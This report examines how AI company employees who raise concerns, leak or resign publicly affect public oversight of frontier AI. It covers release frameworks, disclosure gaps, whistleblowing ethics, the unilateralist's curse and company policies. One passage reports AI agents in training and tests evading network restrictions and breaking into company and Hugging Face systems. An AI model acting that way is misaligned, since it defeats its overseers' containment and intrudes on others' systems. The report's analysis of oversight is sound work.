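# How employees who speak publicly about AI systems affect public involvement in AI decisions

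## Who makes decisions about AI systems, and what employees know that the public does not

Employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies sometimes tell regulators or reporters about faults or dangers in the systems they build, and a few resign and publish their reasons. Workers in hospitals, banks and aircraft factories have long done the same. AI differs from these industries in that a handful of private firms make most of the important decisions about the technology, usually out of public view. These firms, called frontier AI companies, train the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

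Employees who speak publicly about AI may give voters, legislators, regulators and courts more say over it. Whether they do depends first on who makes the decisions now and what employees know that everyone else does not.

### The decisions and who takes them

Five decisions come up repeatedly in disputes over AI: what to train, how to test it, when to release it, whom to sell it to, and when to call the police about a user.

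Release decisions have the clearest written rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Company leaders appoint the panel's members and can act without the panel, which has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors may reverse a decision. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described a board committee that can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The board's check on the chief executive is therefore also internal to the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026)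 published on 28 May to meet new legal requirements, still refers readers to the same rules.

At Anthropic, an officer oversees compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the directors, must approve a risk report only in special cases, such as when the company decides to go ahead partly because a model adds little risk to what competitors' models already pose. Since April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer (Anthropic, 2026).

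The same documents cover training and testing. OpenAI commits to stop developing a model that reaches the company's highest danger level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic once implied that it would pause in a comparable situation. It removed that language in February 2026 but says it remains free to pause. At both companies, employees judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. Outside testers also take part, but OpenAI decides which releases warrant them.

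Companies publish much less about how they choose customers. In 2024 Anthropic described a plan to consider how trustworthy a partner is, and how beneficial its intended use would be, before adjusting safeguards for that partner. Otherwise, managers treat these choices as ordinary business decisions and settle them by contract.

The decision about the police is the most likely to affect people who have never used the product. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company sends the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others to a small trained team. The team can ban the account, and OpenAI "may" refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI's later *Our commitment to community safety* explains that people review these conversations because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without capturing what the user intends.

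In February 2026, there was a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by a political strategist, had overruled recommendations to alert police about the alleged shooter. OpenAI denies the allegation. If it is true, the town's residents had no way of knowing that OpenAI staff had argued for a warning and been overruled.

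Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that at most AI laboratories, outsiders can "ask, warn or publish" but cannot stop anything. Governments are a partial exception because they can regulate within their own borders, but they need to know what is going on to do that well.

### What outsiders cannot see

A company may use a new model for months before the public hears of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that do sensitive work inside the developer, such as producing training data or helping to build the next model. It cites Anthropic's reports that staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development and that the model made them about four times as productive on average. Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to publish it. *Internal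 Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the problem to rules under which most duties to disclose begin when a company releases a system.

Some newer laws apply before an AI system is released, but the reports they require on internal use go privately to regulators. Charnock and colleagues want more openness, but they would still share sensitive details only with regulators and trusted third parties, and give the public summaries. Details of internal work could help a rival, and details of safeguards could help an attacker. Even under this plan, the public would see less than a company's engineers do.

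Test results are partly public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites an index that scored 14 developers in 2024 on what they disclosed. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for the measures taken against them and 15% for the effects of the models once in use. Those figures are old for this industry and predate several disclosure laws, but companies still select what they publish. For a major release, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasoning, with redactions where it sees a need. Its employees can also ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, which is not on that list. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic staff with regular clearance receive the company's risk reports without redactions.

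These two rules let a fairly wide group of employees, well beyond the executives, compare what the company knew with what it told the public.

Security practices are harder to judge from outside, though companies have a better reason to keep them secret. OpenAI states that it encrypts its unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and uses controls such as requiring several people to approve access. Readers of that statement cannot tell how well these measures work. Bommasani and colleagues found it unclear whether leading developers had adopted several protections that specialists recommend, including ways to detect theft by employees. Invited outsiders can learn more. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found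 several new weaknesses.

Internal dissent may be the best hidden of the things employees know and the public does not. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record, before each major decision, who objected and what they said, and that the public at least be told whether anyone objected. Without such a record, outsiders learn of an objection only if the company or the objector reveals it, or if it comes out in a court case.

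Employees' knowledge is also incomplete. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but that its wider significance became clear only with an audit in July. An employee who sees only one team's logs can miss a danger, or presumably see one where none exists.

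### Where a worried employee can go

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports what they believe is wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The worker need not turn out to be right. Nor need anyone have broken the law: Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be plainly risky and yet perfectly legal. (Whether the law then protects the worker is another matter.)

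Employees can raise a concern through internal channels, which are routes inside the company. They can first tell a manager, then use a hotline or similar reporting line, which may be anonymous, and then go to the board or one of its committees. Anthropic has an anonymous line for suspected breaches of its scaling policy, and in February 2026 it added a way for staff to make informal inquiries first. OpenAI lists "employee escalation" among the ways it detects safety incidents.

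An external report goes to a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislature, and may be kept from the public. Public disclosure means telling the press or the public directly, by name or anonymously. Some employees go further and resign with a public statement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the laboratories were racing toward self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives". Employees who resign can speak more freely, but they lose access to what the company does next.

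Employees can take these routes in any order. The company has less control over information the further it spreads from the employee's team. For example, a manager may be able to keep a concern within the team, but the company can't take back a story after a newspaper publishes it.

Public statements by insiders also differ in how far outsiders can check them and in who bears the consequences. In 2018, Christopher Wylie spoke under his own name about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested around 50 million Facebook profiles. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, counts Wylie among the few technology whistleblowers who had risked liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements, and notes that federal inquiries followed. When insiders give their names, readers can consider who they are and why they are speaking, but the company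 can also identify whom to sue.

When an employee leaks information anonymously, the journalist has to check it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* opens with a former reader of ChatGPT messages, introduced only as Sarah, and describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material. Readers can check little from a first name, so they have to trust the reporter. A leaked document is easier to verify because it contains the company's own words, though often without the context. In 2024, for example, the news site Vox published exit agreements that put departing OpenAI employees' shares at risk if they criticised the company.

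An authorised statement is public speech by employees that their employer permits or endorses, which distinguishes it from whistleblowing. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests methods for keeping AI systems to their intended goals. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent, said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe, and stayed in the job. The company evidently tolerated this. Such a statement can be as alarming as a leak, but the speaker runs less risk and the employer keeps some control over what happens next.

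### Why contracts and shares keep people quiet

Two kinds of contract restrict what employees can say publicly. Non-disclosure agreements forbid sharing confidential information, while non-disparagement agreements forbid criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Suppose a former engineer says that a company skipped a planned safety test. If that fact is secret, disclosing it may breach a non-disclosure agreement. If the press has already reported it and the engineer adds only that the decision was reckless, the comment probably doesn't breach a non-disclosure agreement, but it would still breach a non-disparagement agreement. Statutes override these agreements in some situations, though an employee may need a lawyer to find out which.

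A company can sue over a breach, but suing is slow and attracts attention. It can act faster by restricting the employee's equity. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, or in rights to shares, which employees earn over several years. While the company remains private, those shares have no open market, so employees can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale. A researcher might have $200,000 in savings and $2 million in shares already earned. If the exit contract lets the company cancel the shares or exclude the holder from the next sale, one critical interview could cost the researcher ten times their savings, without the company having to go to court. Even a clause that no court would enforce can deter an employee who is unwilling to challenge it.

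### What public involvement means

Public involvement is how people outside a company learn about, debate and influence its decisions, directly or through legislators, regulators and courts. It has four parts, and success in one does not guarantee success in the next.

To take part in decisions about AI, people first have to be informed. In September 2026, an American journalist revealed some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI already had on its servers. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covered the Canadian government's response. Once informed, people can debate what they have learned in the press, in legislatures and among themselves, though even loud debate may change nothing.

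The third part is action through representatives, regulators or courts. That same month, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported the province's allegation that the company had flagged the conversations and failed to warn police. In a lawsuit, a public body can demand documents and ask for a remedy, which a reader of a news story cannot do. Not every such step can be credited to a whistleblower, though. A shooting on this scale would have drawn journalists and lawyers to OpenAI whatever its staff did, and any claim that an employee's words led a government to act has to allow for that.

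Finally, people can take part directly, through consultations, ballot measures and protest. Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026 and took public comments for six weeks. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft of their California report in March 2025, collected responses through a feedback form, and listed the resulting changes in the final version that June. In both cases the drafters could ignore the comments. Where the law allows ballot measures, however, a majority of voters can bind a company even if it objects.

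## Theory: when employees speak, when they are believed, and when they should stay silent

### Leaving, objecting or keeping quiet

Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company finds that a model due for release next week gives usable help with making a dangerous pathogen. The managers have seen the results and decided to go ahead with the release. The researcher can quit, object, or stay and say nothing more.

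The economist Albert Hirschman gave these choices their usual names in a 1970 book about organisations in decline. Exit means leaving. Voice means complaining or pressing for change, whether by talking to a manager or protesting openly. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people slow to leave and gives them a reason to try voice first. According to *Taking Voice Seriously*, political scientists before Hirschman tended to assume that people who did not protest had acquiesced, and overlooked, for example, union members who disliked their leaders and left.

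Quitting quietly may be the easiest choice for the researcher, but the company learns little from it. Hirschman's 1980 essay *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which shares its main title with his earlier book, contrasts the rich detail of a complaint with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". A firm may not even notice that customers are unhappy when they keep switching among equally bad suppliers, because each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. The same could happen with AI staff. If one worried researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic while another goes the other way, neither company is short of a researcher or has to ask why they moved. The most worried people are also likely to leave first, so the colleagues who remain have fewer allies in the next argument.

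Hirschman wrote mainly about customers and members. Employees are in a weaker position because, unlike customers who complain about a car, they may put their income at risk by objecting. Managers may also take an objection as disloyalty, so the most loyal employees may be the ones who keep quiet. Employees can combine exit and voice, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. When an employee resigns this way, outsiders learn the reasons for the departure.

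Hirschman expected safety problems to prompt more voice than other faults do. People who dislike the taste of a firm's food buy another brand, but they complain about a health hazard. He thought that when the public interest is at stake, some people stop seeing advocacy as a burden and find it rewarding in itself. He had in mind the American protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University. But he also noted that everyone enjoys the benefits of a good policy, including people who did nothing to get it, so even those who care a good deal may wait for someone else to act. Twenty researchers could all want to stop the release while each waits for another to speak.

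### When speaking is worth the risk

A simple rule covers much of the researcher's calculation. Let *p* be the chance that speaking changes the outcome, *V* the value the researcher puts on that change, *q* the chance of retaliation, and *C* what retaliation would cost. Speaking is worthwhile when

*p* × *V* > *q* × *C*

To measure the benefit and cost of speaking in dollars, let *V* be the most the researcher would pay to stop the release. All the figures here are invented. Suppose *V* is $1 million and a named warning has a 20% chance of working, so the expected benefit is $200,000. Retaliation would cost the researcher $1.7 million in shares and $300,000 in lost pay and legal fees, or $2 million in total. If the chance of retaliation is 50%, the expected cost is $1 million, and the researcher stays silent. The table compares this with three other situations.

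| Situation | Chance of changing the outcome | Expected benefit | Chance of retaliation | Cost of retaliation | Expected cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named, no protection | 20% | $200,000 | 50% | $2 million | $1 million | Silence |
| Named, shares protected | 20% | $200,000 | 50% | $300,000 | $150,000 | Speak |
| Anonymous, no protection | 8% | $80,000 | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 | Silence |
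| Anonymous, shares protected | 8% | $80,000 | 5% | $300,000 | $15,000 | Speak |

Protection in this example reduces the cost of retaliation by securing the researcher's shares, but the researcher still bears the other $300,000. A law strict enough to deter the employer would also reduce the chance of retaliation. Anonymity mainly reduces that chance, but it also makes the warning less likely to work, because people hesitate to act on the word of someone they can't question.

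Once the shares are safe, the researcher does slightly better by staying anonymous, with a net gain of $65,000 instead of $50,000. The public does much worse, because the chance of stopping the release falls from 20% to 8%. Protections designed mainly around anonymity are likely to involve this trade-off.

The rule can also explain why a researcher would wait for a colleague to speak, since it considers only the difference the researcher makes. If there is a 60% chance that a colleague will give the same warning anyway, to the same effect, the researcher adds only 8 percentage points to the chance of success. The expected benefit falls to $80,000, less than the $150,000 expected cost of speaking by name even with the shares protected. If all the colleagues reason this way, the release may go ahead without any of them giving a warning.

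The rule helps predict whether people will speak, but it is a poor guide to whether they should, because *V* depends on what the researcher would pay, and the safety of a million strangers may be worth far more than one person's savings. The rewards of taking part that Hirschman described also belong on the left-hand side of the rule. Someone who would be ashamed to stay silent may speak even with almost no hope of success.

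### Why some warnings are more believable

A warning is easier to believe when giving a false one would harm the person who gives it, which economists call costly signalling. An employee who gives their name and describes a particular test lets colleagues, reporters and the company's lawyers check the story. An employee who made it up can expect to lose their career and perhaps a lawsuit, while one who told the truth can at least hope to be vindicated. Employees who own shares also lose money if their warning lowers the company's value, so greed is a poor explanation of why they speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he expected to lose his equity because he would not promise to refrain from criticism, so money is an unlikely motive for his speaking out.

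Such a sacrifice is good evidence that the speaker is sincere but weaker evidence that they are right, because an engineer can misread a log and give up a fortune in good faith. According to *The Sound of Silence*, a review by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, the line between whistleblowing and exaggeration is thin and fuzzy, and people draw it mostly by the type of wrongdoing and by whether the speaker seems to want personal gain or a benefit for others.

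Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a sense of how much the speaker's identity matters. Take 1,000 invented releases, of which 100 hide a serious danger, so that the chance before any warning is 10%. Suppose a named insider warns the public in 40% of the dangerous cases and 4% of the safe ones. That makes 40 correct warnings and 36 false ones, and a reader who sees such a warning should put the chance of danger at 40 in 76, or about 53%:

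(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.04) ≈ 0.53

Now suppose an anonymous source warns in 50% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the safe ones. That produces 50 correct warnings and 180 false ones, so the chance of danger after a warning is only about 22%. Anonymous sources catch more of the real dangers here, but they raise five times as many false alarms. These numbers are illustrative, and real rates could be quite different. If officials act in proportion to their belief, the drop from 53% to 22% is proportionally about the same as the drop from a 20% to an 8% chance of success in the table.

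Independent corroboration can close the gap. A second anonymous source who reached the same conclusion independently would raise the chance from 22% to 41%, and a third would raise it to 63%. A second source who had read the same mistaken memo as the first would add almost nothing.

The same arithmetic applies when nobody speaks. Without a named warning, the chance of danger in this example falls from 10% to 6.5%, so silence is mildly reassuring. If exit contracts deter nine in ten of the people who would have given a warning, whether correct or mistaken, the chance falls only to 9.7%. A company that pays its former staff to keep quiet therefore can't cite their silence as good evidence that its models are safe.

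### Ethical tests for going public

Even a researcher who would be believed and could bear the consequences may wonder whether going public is right. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, considers whistleblowing within an organisation, to the authorities and to the media, and finds that going to the media raises the most ethical questions. People are quick to revile such whistleblowers as traitors or praise them as heroes.

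*Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (Bok, 1980) describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within the organisation where they work. In the philosopher Sissela Bok's analysis, this is difficult because it combines dissent, an accusation and a breach of loyalty. A researcher who dissents should therefore make sure of the facts. An accusation can end the careers of the managers accused, so they deserve a fair account of what they knew. A breach of loyalty is hard to defend if the researcher never tried to settle the matter inside the organisation.

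According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, another philosopher, Ronald Duska, argues that there is no loyalty to breach because a company is not the kind of thing a person can owe loyalty to. Even if he is right, the researcher may owe something to colleagues and has probably signed a confidentiality agreement.

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed more definite tests, which Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes. Engineers may go public about a product's safety if

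1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors; and
3. having got no satisfaction, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

They have a duty to go public only if, in addition,

4. they have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

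The release is a week away, so the pathogen researcher may not have time to reach the board. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a more lenient version of the third test, under which employees need to use only as many internal procedures as is reasonable given the danger to others and their own safety. An EBSCO reference article reports that experts generally agree employees should raise concerns internally first, unless the danger is immediate or the employer could use the time to remove or cover up evidence.

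The conditions for a duty to speak publicly are harder to meet in AI. Few researchers can have strong evidence that a newspaper story would stop a release. TU Delft requires only good reason to believe that it probably would, at a reasonable sacrifice, but even that is a lot to ask of someone who has never dealt with a reporter. The employee's documents must also convince an impartial observer. A failed safety test could do that, but a forecast that AI will escape human control within a decade probably couldn't, because informed people disagree about it, so under De George's tests employees have the weakest duty to speak about the largest alleged danger.

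The philosopher Michael Davis thought these tests did not fit real whistleblowers well, because whistleblowers often suffer badly, often reveal wrongs other than physical harm, and seldom prevent the harm they reveal. He argued instead that employees have a duty to reveal serious wrongdoing when silence would make them complicit in it. His main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the commission investigating the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly could no longer save the crew, but he could refuse to help falsify the record. Defenders of De George reply that a false record of such an event is itself a harm, and that his conditions were never meant to cover every justified case.

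The complicity theory fits some AI cases well. It gives an evaluator a reason to correct a misleading public summary that uses their careful results, even if nobody is yet in danger. It is less useful to an engineer who learns by accident about another team's misconduct, although the public may need that information just as much.

Another question is how much anyone can fairly demand of employees. The Ethics Centre criticizes De George's guidelines for leaving out the moral courage they require. Boot asks whether whistleblowing goes beyond duty, since employers demote, bully and dismiss whistleblowers, and some go to prison. If these risks excuse silence, better legal protection would weaken that excuse.

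### The right to know about a risk

These tests all concern the employee's conscience, but a separate argument concerns the people in danger. *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* (2011) traces it to American activists of the 1970s, who held that society has a right to know if someone poses a risk to it. People who don't know of a danger can't avoid it, vote on it or sue over it.

Katyal gives an example from 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge against Facebook over a tool that let employers show job advertisements, including ones for roofing and driving, only to men. The organisation struggled to find women to bring the complaint because, as its lawyer explained, Facebook users don't know what they are not seeing.

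During the 1990s, policymakers in some countries came to prefer internal reporting as a way to balance the interests of organisations and the public. An employer could fix the problem without a scandal, and the worker could be protected against reprisals. This works well when managers fix the problem. When they understand the risk and decide to run it, as in the pathogen case, the people who might be harmed still don't know about it. Bommasani and colleagues make a related case for protecting AI whistleblowers, who can reveal more than developers choose to disclose. A right to know about a risk is narrower than a right to read all of a company's files.

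### Trade secrets and hazardous details

Companies can fairly object that leaks help rivals and attackers, but secrecy also harms people. Katyal notes that courts have refused to let criminal defendants see the source code of software that produced the evidence against them, and proposes whistleblower protection as a counterweight to trade secrecy. The companies' objection is much weaker when someone describes a danger to a regulator than when someone posts internal files online. The pathogen researcher could say which test the model failed, and that managers knew, without revealing how the model works or which questions produced the dangerous answers.

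Even a summary can be dangerous to share. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the group think publication too dangerous, but one member mentions the discovery at a conference and the details soon spread. The paper also describes a real case from the late 1970s, when only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Their aim is understandable, but voters probably did not need to know the mechanism to scrutinise nuclear policy.

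Biologists have found options between full disclosure and silence. After two studies that some people thought could help weapons makers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content and take outside advice before publishing. An AI employee whose story contains dangerous information could likewise ask a trusted specialist to read it before a journalist does, if the law allows the employee to share it with the specialist.

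### The unilateralist's curse

The more employees who could disclose something, the more likely it is that at least one will do so wrongly. Suppose a disclosure would do more harm than good, and each of 20 well-meaning employees has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to make it. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one disclosure is 64%. With *N* employees and an individual chance *p*, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which exceeds 99% for 100 employees at the same 5%.

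Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The person who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone, even though nobody in the example is selfish or unusually careless. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid more than any other bidder thought the item was worth.

In Bostrom and colleagues' more detailed model, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. When the true value is below zero by the size of a typical error, four people are enough to make it about as likely as not that someone acts. They recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become just unwilling enough to act alone to cancel the bias toward action. People could do this by pooling their evidence, holding a vote, or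 demanding a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, with a typical error of 1, the best threshold for the estimated value is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, is the obvious counterexample. The papers showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the failures. They add that a vote that included outsiders, who also had a stake in the war, might have favoured the leak. They also suggest that if other pressures already make people too reluctant to act alone, the unilateralist's curse may bring the number of such acts closer to the right level.

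The last reply matters most for AI companies, because the model leaves out retaliation. Suppose fear of retaliation deters nine in ten of the employees who would otherwise speak. Each employee's chance of making the harmful disclosure falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 makes it falls from 64% to about 10%. But fear also deters justified disclosures. If each employee would have had a 30% chance of making one, that chance falls to 3%, and the chance that at least one employee makes it falls from nearly 100% to 46%. Whether there are too many disclosures or too few depends on whether the curse or fear of retaliation has the stronger effect.

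An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, challenges the curse more directly and defends unilateral action as beneficial on the whole. Another, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, finds that people who learn from what others do suffer less from the problem, though it doesn't dispute the original argument. Such learning is broadly in line with the principle of conformity. The pathogen researcher could start by asking why colleagues with the same evidence have kept quiet. If they found a flaw in the test, the researcher should reconsider. If they were afraid for their shares, their silence is weak evidence about the danger. The 64% figure applies only if the employees make their mistakes independently. If all 20 rely on the same fallible test, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a harmful disclosure is closer to 5%.

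Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse can also work in reverse, when any one person can block an action. Internal channels often work this way. If a complaint has to pass five managers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly stopping it, there is a 41% chance that it never reaches the board. An employee who keeps a concern inside the company to avoid acting alone may only be letting the most complacent manager decide. A private report to a regulator bypasses the managers and is easier to correct than a newspaper story. Since the curse is worst for actions that nobody can undo, it supports trying the regulator before the press more than it supports saying nothing.

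### Alarm as advertising

Some people suspect that frightening statements about AI are a sales technique. If a company's staff warn that its next model could overpower humanity, investors also hear that the company is building something extraordinarily powerful. Suppose a company would let its employees give such a warning in 60% of the cases where it was true and 50% of those where it was false. By Bayes' rule, a reader who thought the claim had a 10% chance of being true before the warning should put it at less than 12% afterwards. An authorised statement about vague future powers deserves little weight if neither the speaker nor the employer risks anything by making it.

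This suspicion is less plausible when the warning is specific and embarrasses the company. Evan Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe is unlikely to have been meant to attract customers. Revealing that managers had skipped a safety test is even less plausible as advertising, since it invites lawsuits. Former employees who gave up their shares don't profit from a rise in the company's value, though they may have a grudge or a new job with a rival. Such motives matter much more when readers have only the speaker's word than when they have documents. A genuine test record shows the same result whatever the leaker's motive, although a leaker with an agenda can still choose which records to release.

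## What company policies promise employees who raise a concern

Most ethicists would want the pathogen researcher to raise the concern inside the company first. Whether that is wise depends partly on what the company promises to do about the concern and for the person who raises it, and few companies make those promises public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers nine leading AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Of these, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a whistleblower policy.

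### OpenAI's policy

In October 2024, after the public row over its non-disparagement agreements, OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns, which was three pages long. The 13-page version that OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union, so an American researcher who resigns to speak freely may lose the policy's protection.

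OpenAI's policy divides concerns into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy, or endangering people's health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, weak safeguards against a known misuse and gaps in the launch process. Intentionally breaking a safety policy counts as misconduct.

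OpenAI employees can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal or compliance teams, security investigators or the Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline. OpenAI prefers that they raise safety concerns in ordinary work discussions, where people know the context, but they can go to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. The line accepts anonymous reports, and Compliance can exchange messages with senders without learning who they are. OpenAI states that it has no access to metadata that would identify the sender. These measures offer little protection if the report concerns a test that only three people ran, because its contents narrow down who could have sent it.

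OpenAI aims to reply to a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns a team, and an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. The employee gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some types of cases, OpenAI may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

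OpenAI reviews safety concerns through a process it distinguishes from a formal investigation. The Compliance team and subject experts consider whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They can leave the decision where it is or take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for the review.

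Suppose the pathogen researcher works at OpenAI. If the managers know that the release breaks the Preparedness Framework, the researcher can report misconduct and expect an investigation. But if the framework leaves the decision to those managers, Compliance could conclude that the right people made the decision with full information, and the release would go ahead. The review is better at catching a risk that managers missed than at challenging one they accepted. It still improves on the policy of OpenAI (2024), which sent objections to a launch back to the teams in charge.

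OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, helps a colleague do so, takes part in an investigation or refuses to join in misconduct. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief, so the policy covers honest mistakes. Its definition of retaliation includes subtle treatment, such as deliberately isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a negative performance review can still count as retaliation, but an employee who gets one after raising a concern would presumably have to show that the criticism was a pretext.

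Under OpenAI's policy, staff may report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first, and the company promises not to retaliate if they report in good faith. The policy links to the California attorney general's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems.

OpenAI's policy lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct, alongside theft and bribery. Only the European appendix mentions that the law may protect public disclosure, and it limits this to cases where an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time, the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or a report to the authorities could lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. In a statement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) adds that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

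In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI chose the answer that its policy broadly protects disclosure to outsiders, including accredited journalists, but the note it added mentioned only government agencies. The policy itself does not promise to protect an employee in San Francisco who calls a reporter.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders, had criticised the 2024 policy in detail. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judges that the new version at least partly addresses 8 of its 13 recommendations, but still finds no right of appeal, no separate process for complaints about senior leaders and little evidence that Compliance is independent of executives. The promises may also be hard to enforce, because a policy doesn't necessarily give employees rights that a court would uphold. American technology companies usually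 employ people "at will", which means the company can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while unpublished internal policies cover other misconduct. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the company wrote it for employees and board members, though research partners also seem able to use it. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president. Anthropic promises confidentiality and forbids retaliation.

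The officer also oversees compliance with the scaling policy, so an employee who reports a breach may be telling the officer that the officer's own oversight failed. The channel also covers less whenever Anthropic loosens the policy. In February 2026, the company removed its language about pausing, so an employee who thinks it should pause now has a weaker case that it is breaking its own rules. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that staff could also report safety concerns that involved no policy breach, and misleading statements to regulators or the public. If those promises are in the internal policies, outsiders can't read the terms.

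Google's code of conduct lists whom staff can approach with a concern and which concerns it covers. It includes a promise of no retaliation and applies to the wider workforce, such as contractors. In its survey answers, Google presented the code as its public whistleblower policy and mentioned several internal policies that add to it. The Future of Life Institute does not count the code as a full policy.

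Google's survey answers are more specific than its code. It told the Future of Life Institute that it confirms receipt of reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee may go to the board or to a regulator. Google also acknowledged that its agreements can limit public disclosure, though not reports inside the company or to regulators. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited Google's openness about its policy as an example of progress. Google's staff can presumably read the internal policies, but voters and legislators have to rely on the company's description of them.

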